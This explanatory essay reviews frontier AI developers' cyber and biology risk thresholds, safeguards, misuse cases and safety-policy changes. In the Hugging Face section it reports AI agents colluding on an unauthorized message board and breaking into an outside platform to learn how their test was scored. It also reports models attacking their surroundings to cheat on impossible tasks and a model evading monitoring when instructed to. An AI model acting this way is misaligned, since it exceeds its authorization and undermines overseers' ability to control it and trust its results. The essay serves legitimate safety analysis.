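When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. Persistent attackers will still sometimes get past the refusals, so OpenAI adds other safeguards, including classifiers and stricter limits on suspicious accounts.

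OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, held back some larger runs for longer and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It released Astra 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. The company believes its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Outsiders can't easily check this against the framework, which never specified what safeguards the Critical level should have.

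OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists threshold tests for both High and Critical capabilities in biology, but only for Critical in cybersecurity, presumably because High capability in cybersecurity is no longer in doubt.

### Whether AI helped novices or sped up skilled attackers

These ratings concern what a model could do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on what attackers had done with Claude since December 2025. It argued that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and described individuals and small groups running campaigns against many victims. According to the report, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. None of these cyber cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

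| Attacker | Reach of the campaign | What Anthropic reports about earlier skill |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Nothing specific |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two computing undergraduates | About 50 targets, with data or access taken from at least three | Relevant studies; one student had been an intern at a security company |
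| Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Many companies, including a software provider whose breach exposed about 200 of its customers | The group was already known for large data thefts |
| A Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations targeted, with email taken from at least eight | Methods and targets consistent with state espionage |

The activist's campaign is the most striking because one person did all of it. The activist targeted European political parties, news organizations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software, and took donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications that included children's data. One campaign platform alone yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then built and anonymously published a search engine that let anyone look up people connected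 with a political movement.

This shows that one person can now do work that used to take a team, but not that the person was a novice. Anthropic writes of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced threats, but gives no evidence of what this activist could do before. The campaign involved custom tools and a previously undocumented flaw in website software. Because the activist used Claude to develop the exploit for that flaw, either a skilled programmer or a beginner could have produced these results.

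The students come closer to the frameworks' idea of a non-expert. Their group set up automated research that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, which would be impressive for experienced professionals. But both students were studying computing, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so they had more relevant training than most people with a science degree. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the work each member of the group did.

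ShinyHunters and the Russian group mainly gained speed and scale from AI. In one breach, suspected ShinyHunters members went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. The Russian group's agents detected when security products had recognized its tools, then rebuilt the tools.

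The extortion cases are the best sign that AI can give attackers skills they lack. Anthropic says the operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the model. Even an experienced criminal can be a beginner with an unfamiliar database, so a model may speed up one part of that person's attack and provide the missing skill for another.

Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It has no comparison group, so it can't say how many of the 14 break-ins the activist would have managed without Claude. These hand-picked cases are good evidence that AI can multiply a capable attacker's output, and weaker evidence that it turns novices into capable attackers.

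In several of the worst break-ins, a person directed every step, so more automation doesn't always mean more harm. None of the campaigns caused a known catastrophe, but theft can lead toward physical danger. In one campaign, attackers broke into an energy company and then claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes.

### A controlled trial and government tests

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 people, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair access to an AI coding tool that ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other had no AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network.

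The people with AI reported more valid findings on more machines than those without it, and more of them reached the network's internal systems, but the highest individual score went to someone without AI. The same AI working alone under the same conditions did not get into any internal machines. This supports the view that models multiply human effort, but the headline results don't separate beginners from experienced testers, so they can't show who gained most.

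The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests stronger models working alone. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* mainly measures how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The later estimate implies almost sixfold growth over a year, rather than nearly tripling.

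Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure their limits. Lyptus Research, a safety research company that tested ten security professionals for comparison, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

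AISI also has two cyber ranges, which *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

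These results conflict with the penetration-testing trial less than they seem to, because Mythos Preview is a much stronger model than the one in the trial and AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. The simulated networks are also small and have no active defenders, and AISI says its evidence doesn't show how the models would do against defended, real-world systems. Even so, the industrial result makes it harder to dismiss attacks on infrastructure as beyond a model's ability.

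### Defenders with the same tools

Finding security flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers. OpenAI, for example, said it was reporting the two zero-days from Astra's test to the software's maintainers. Whether a new model helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on who gets it first and how quickly people install fixes.

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a new model can find 90 of them. If the maker gets the model first, fixes all 90 and persuades everyone to update, attackers who later get the same model will find little to use. If both sides get it on the same day, the maker has to fix 90 flaws while an attacker needs only one. Users who never update may be worse off than before, because a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers.

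This is a good reason to let defenders use a new model early, but their head start is shrinking. AISI found that models with published weights trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Anyone can run such a model without the developer's safeguards. Restrictions on a closed model may therefore give defenders about half a year, minus the time they need to repair their systems.

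Safeguards can also hinder defenders, and OpenAI expects Astra's protections to slow or stop some legitimate security work. If a filter keeps a hospital's security staff from finding a flaw, attackers can still exploit it, whereas a mistaken block in biology may delay a vaccine without giving attackers anything to exploit.

### A break-in without a malicious user

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. METR investigated the attack, which did not involve Astra, and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

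A usage policy helps little in such a case because there is no customer to refuse or ban. Most misuse thresholds don't fit either, since they measure how much a model helps a person who wants to do harm. OpenAI's High cyber level is a partial exception. The company's Preparedness Framework warns that a model that can evade sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk, and it requires safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cyber is the only category in which a High rating clearly brings such a requirement.

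OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had suitable protections but hadn't applied them to its own test.

OpenAI later created a simulated test in which models were given very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. (OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test.) This is encouraging, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when testers instruct it to. When a model is harder to monitor, the company depends more on its continued good behavior.

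Agents can also exceed what they are authorized to do while working for honest people. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, testing outside the permitted systems rose sharply among participants with AI, even though a person was supervising the model.

### Whether the thresholds are too vague or too high

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". It also objects that High requires automation, because a model could make human hackers far more dangerous before it automated anything. This matters because in the penetration-testing trial, the model helped people do more even though it failed when working alone.

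The objection about automation depends on how one reads "including by" in OpenAI's High threshold, which covers models that remove bottlenecks "including by" automating attacks. Automation could be one example among several, in which case a model that let each hacker work ten times as fast would also qualify. OpenAI could easily settle the question by confirming this reading while it rewrites the framework.

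OpenAI assigned the Critical rating less than 17 months after publishing the current text, so the level was within reach, but it may still be too high. It emphasizes hardened targets, while the attackers in Anthropic's cases mostly relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and other familiar weaknesses. A model that can't defeat a hardened system could still do enormous damage to badly protected hospitals and town governments. The High level fits that danger better, provided that OpenAI counts growth in the number of attacks as well as their difficulty.

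One reply is that a high threshold is less dangerous in cyber than in biology. According to the same commentary, people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and a developer can then withdraw a model that customers use only through its servers. Anthropic's cases partly support this, since it found the campaigns and closed accounts, but it did so after the attackers had taken the data.

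Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a precise list of hardened systems would soon be out of date. Developers could keep the general wording and publish, with each new model, the systems they counted as hardened and the results that would have changed the rating. OpenAI disclosed that its tests of Astra included a hardened browser and operating system, but it didn't say what results would have kept the model at High.

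## What developers do once a threshold is crossed

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the protections on its weaker models include training them to refuse harmful requests and a channel for reporting weaknesses. When the company treats a model as over the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, it adds classifiers, vetting for users who need exemptions, controls against theft and continual searches for weaknesses in the other measures. It first did this in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4.

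Developers usually respond to scams and harassment by having the model refuse and by banning accounts. These measures are too weak when someone wants help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because users can sometimes get past a refusal with further prompting, and developers often ban an account only after the user has the answer.

For a model at its High level, OpenAI expects staff to write a case that lists the ways severe harm could come about, matches each one to a safeguard and reports how well the safeguard works. The Preparedness Framework suggests three claims staff can make about malicious users: the model won't help them, monitoring will catch them in time, or the people with access can be trusted. The framework requires that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it sets no figure for how strong the case must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*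 approves of the general direction but finds it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

### What each protection is for

A classifier is separate from the model it monitors, so it can block an answer the model would have given. Anthropic uses two kinds. Fast classifiers check conversations as they happen and block dangerous answers. More powerful ones check conversations afterward for signs that someone has got past the fast ones or tried to.

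Vetted access is for people whose work the classifiers would otherwise hinder, such as vaccine researchers. The developer checks who they are and then relaxes some of the blocks. Developers don't need a similar exception for scam filters because no profession has to write convincing scam emails in bulk, although security trainers come closest.

Theft protection matters because a ban can't stop someone who has a copy of the weights. How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside software. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security must stop. It reasoned that novices pose a danger when large numbers of people can use a model without safeguards, and that a general way around the safeguards is more likely to allow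 this than theft is. This seems right if the thief keeps the weights, but less so if the thief publishes them.

For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to what the research organization RAND calls SL4. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, says this level would protect against theft by governments. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 alone.

Outside testing checks the other three protections. Anthropic pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its safeguards, and OpenAI's framework provides for independent stress tests if good ones are available. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols include a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises and rules on conflicts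 of interest, disputes and publication.

Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports has been more limited. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered only the August report's misalignment section and relied on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it redacted nothing. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any section, including those on weapons, but according to Mowshowitz it had not requested one when the report came out.

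### Months of help or a single answer

The threat model for novices assumes a long project. In Active Site's laboratory trial, beginners had 39 sessions, and few finished even a simplified set of tasks. Someone working alone on a real weapon would probably need good answers to many questions over weeks or months. Safeguards against novices can therefore miss an occasional harmful answer and still work, as long as nobody gets reliable help for long.

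Anthropic worries most about what it calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a universal one gets detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a subject. Someone who needs answers to many questions gets much less help from a jailbreak that works on only one.

If monitoring detects only 5% of dangerous exchanges, a user who needs three answers has about an 86% chance of going undetected (0.95³), while one who needs a hundred has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰). Even weak monitoring is therefore effective against a long project if the developer acts on what it finds. This calculation assumes that the chance of detection is independent for each exchange. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because the same technique may hide every exchange.

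If short exchanges are enough, most of this advantage disappears. A trained scientist might be missing only one piece of a project and could get it before anyone closes the account. The developer then has to stop the first dangerous answer, which means blocking more questions that are probably innocent and checking users before they ask.

Novices might benefit from short exchanges too. In SecureBio's reanalysis of the laboratory trial, nearly half of the participants with AI who requested materials for one task used the wrong ones, a mistake that a single good answer could have prevented. They still had weeks of practical work ahead, so the assumption about novices remains fairly sound. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a person has learned.

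Because novel weapons are the harder problem, Anthropic intends to extend its protections to more uses of its models and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting weapons projects early. It recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to get around reliably.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same model weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the report's security content, Fable has broader blocking classifiers and Mythos is available only by invitation. Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

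A capability threshold applies to the underlying model, so Fable and Mythos must fall on the same side of it. Anthropic's argument that the risk is acceptable depends on the classifiers for Fable, which anyone can use, and more on who the users are for Mythos. Anthropic's policy has allowed for this difference since October 2024, when it began to require intensive attempts to defeat the safeguards on products for the general public, but access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users.

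The two versions need equally strong protection against theft. Someone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos, without either version's classifiers.

Developers can relax some safeguards for vetted users and keep others. For example, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive about biology.

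### Biology questions that Fable wouldn't answer

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a less capable model, which by August was Claude Opus 5, so users often still got an answer. This approach makes more sense for biology, where the concern is how much the stronger model adds, than for scam emails, which the weaker model can also write.

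Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) gives the reasons for the broad block. Fable can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks, and the company found in tests that it could significantly help someone develop a weapon. Harmful work is also hard to tell apart from beneficial work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

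Training a classifier to make such distinctions and resist workarounds takes time. Anthropic says that waiting for a better one would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months. It released the model with a crude filter, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate questions about biology. Programmers and lawyers got the new model sooner, while the filter mainly hindered biologists, doctors, students and patients.

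In August Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology-related questions went to the weaker model. Users should now have much less trouble getting Fable to explain a lab result or a symptom, or to help them study biology, and healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical work.

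With an 85% reduction, a classifier that used to divert 1,000 questions would now divert 150. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the questions diverted before the change were harmless, or what share of all biology questions the classifier still diverts. It also doesn't say how many dangerous questions the new version misses, only that it checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. The improvement for ordinary users is probably large, but the announcement doesn't show how much, if at all, the change reduced safety.

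The remaining blocks affect the people who may have the most to gain. Fable still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Counting blocked questions understates the loss, because a research group that can't use the best model might lose months, while a student who can't get help with homework loses an evening. Anthropic says it will close the gap by giving vetted users access.

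### Eleven months without biology classifiers

A week after it narrowed the block, Anthropic disclosed that some contractors had been using its models without any biology classifiers. These contractors held conversations with the models and rated the answers, which the company uses for training. The Next Web reports that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the contractors' platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

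The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. As a result, the systems that review conversations for misuse received none of the affected traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the least sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. The company had let trusted users work with fewer blocks on the condition that it controlled who they were and monitored what they did, but in this case it was doing neither properly.

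Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written during the eleven months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems
- 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers
- 62 had neither explanation

Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 of the 378. They found a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

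The review is good evidence that nobody openly used the platforms for a weapons project. It is weaker evidence about the exercises, whose transcripts are supposed to look harmful. Even if all 30 transcripts that staff read were fine, up to about 9% of the 378 could still have been a problem. The result also depends on how many dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 overlooked, which can't be determined from the published figures.

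The point about short conversations relies on the assumption that a novice needs sustained help. The total help one person received matters more than the length of a typical conversation, so figures for each person would make the point more reassuring. The 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average 2,660 per person, though most of those were surely ordinary paid work.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. In August, it said the February rating should have been one step higher, at low. The February report did not include the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, although the gap was already open when Anthropic published it. Anthropic also concluded that there were probably more undiscovered problems of this kind than it had thought.

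Changing the rating was reasonable even if no contractor did any harm. A homeowner who finds that the back door has been unlocked for eleven months learns that the house was less safe than it seemed, even if nothing is missing. The homeowner also has some reason to doubt how well they check the other doors.

Other evidence suggested that Anthropic's checks could miss problems for a long time. In April 2026, an outside tip led it to discover that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights or customer data. Mowshowitz points to a separate failure, in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during a test. Anthropic noticed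 only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have found them and not told anyone, so it would be unfair to conclude from the disclosure that Anthropic's safeguards are worse.

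### Promises that depend on competitors

Even perfect safeguards on Claude would do nothing about other companies' models. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform arranged for other models to handle requests that Claude had refused. Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that skips such measures can spend the money on better models or lower prices.

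Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to stop if Anthropic fell behind on safety. Anthropic removed that language when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

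Anthropic said it had introduced its current protections alone and at reasonable cost, but that the next levels might be impossible without collective action. It gave the example of RAND's highest security standard, which RAND describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

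For known weapons, little has changed in practice. Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as the ones it has. The rewrite mainly weakens its commitments about more capable models in the future. It also adds three promises that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained |
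| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, not to its weapons thresholds. A model could therefore replace the world's leading weapons specialists without triggering either promise to delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases but does not commit to one.

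Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They worry that dropping the implied promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they note that the promise was never unconditional. The first version had an exception for an extreme emergency, and the second let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

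They also describe how Anthropic's starting point changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with high standards and could lower them if other developers didn't keep up. Now it begins with lower standards and raises them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches would lead to the same result if all developers had good information about each other. When information is poor, Anthropic will tend to stay with the standards it started with, and it acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

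OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the competitor did, announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully raise overall risk, and share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's.

Fortune reported that critics objected to this clause when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025. The conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest, but they compare OpenAI only with the developer that lowered the standard. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its own standard to just above that of the least careful company, provided it could argue that the overall risk would hardly change.

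Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. For major releases, the framework commits OpenAI to publishing its reasoning, though the company may redact or summarize parts of it. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so all of this may change.

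### For and against marginal reasoning

The argument for considering marginal risk is that safeguards have drawbacks, and a safeguard that prevents nothing isn't worth them. If a scientist and a terrorist can both get an answer from a rival's free model, blocking it in Claude inconveniences the scientist but barely slows the terrorist. A careful company that gives up its customers without improving safety may also lose money and influence it could have used to reduce risk.

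Invented numbers can illustrate the case against judging each company's safeguards by their marginal effect on risk. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% if any model lacks safeguards and zero if all have them. If four companies have no safeguards, the fifth can truthfully say that removing its own would add no risk. Each of the other four can truthfully say that its own lack of safeguards adds none either, yet the total risk is still 1%. If all five had safeguards, the first company to remove them would add the whole 1%.

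Real models aren't interchangeable, so the marginal argument is weaker for whichever developer is ahead. Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 could give attackers abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If so, the marginal argument supports strict safeguards on Fable until another developer releases an equally capable model without them.

The argument also gives companies an incentive to understate their added risk. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic would have had this incentive if it had kept both its old promise and its exception. The new policy is meant to limit this by requiring Anthropic to estimate absolute risk as well, which it defines as the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example with five companies, that estimate would be 1% for each careless company, not zero. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on a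 marginal argument to go ahead, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer's classifiers, monitoring and account bans don't cover people who run their own copies of an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. OpenAI's framework therefore treats publishing weights as a significant change that can require a new safety assessment, even if the company has already released the model in another form. The assessment should also account for changes people could make by training the model further after they download it.

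The best current evidence on how far these models lag behind is for cyberattacks, where the UK's AI Security Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months. The gap in biology could be larger, because a developer might leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data but would find it hard to leave out the knowledge needed to write and repair software. It could also be smaller, because Anthropic's research on distillation suggests that a model can pick up dangerous biological abilities from a stronger model's answers on other subjects.

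If the gap in biology is also about half a year, safeguards on closed models mainly delay misuse. That delay would be less useful than in cybersecurity, because nobody can develop a vaccine against a disease that doesn't exist yet. Governments and suppliers could still use it to improve checks on who buys materials, which would help regardless of which model an attacker used.

Anthropic concludes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, with similar standards in different countries. Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic believes this, it should push harder for regulation than it has. They recognize that the political climate makes this difficult, and Anthropic says safety has made little progress with the US federal government.
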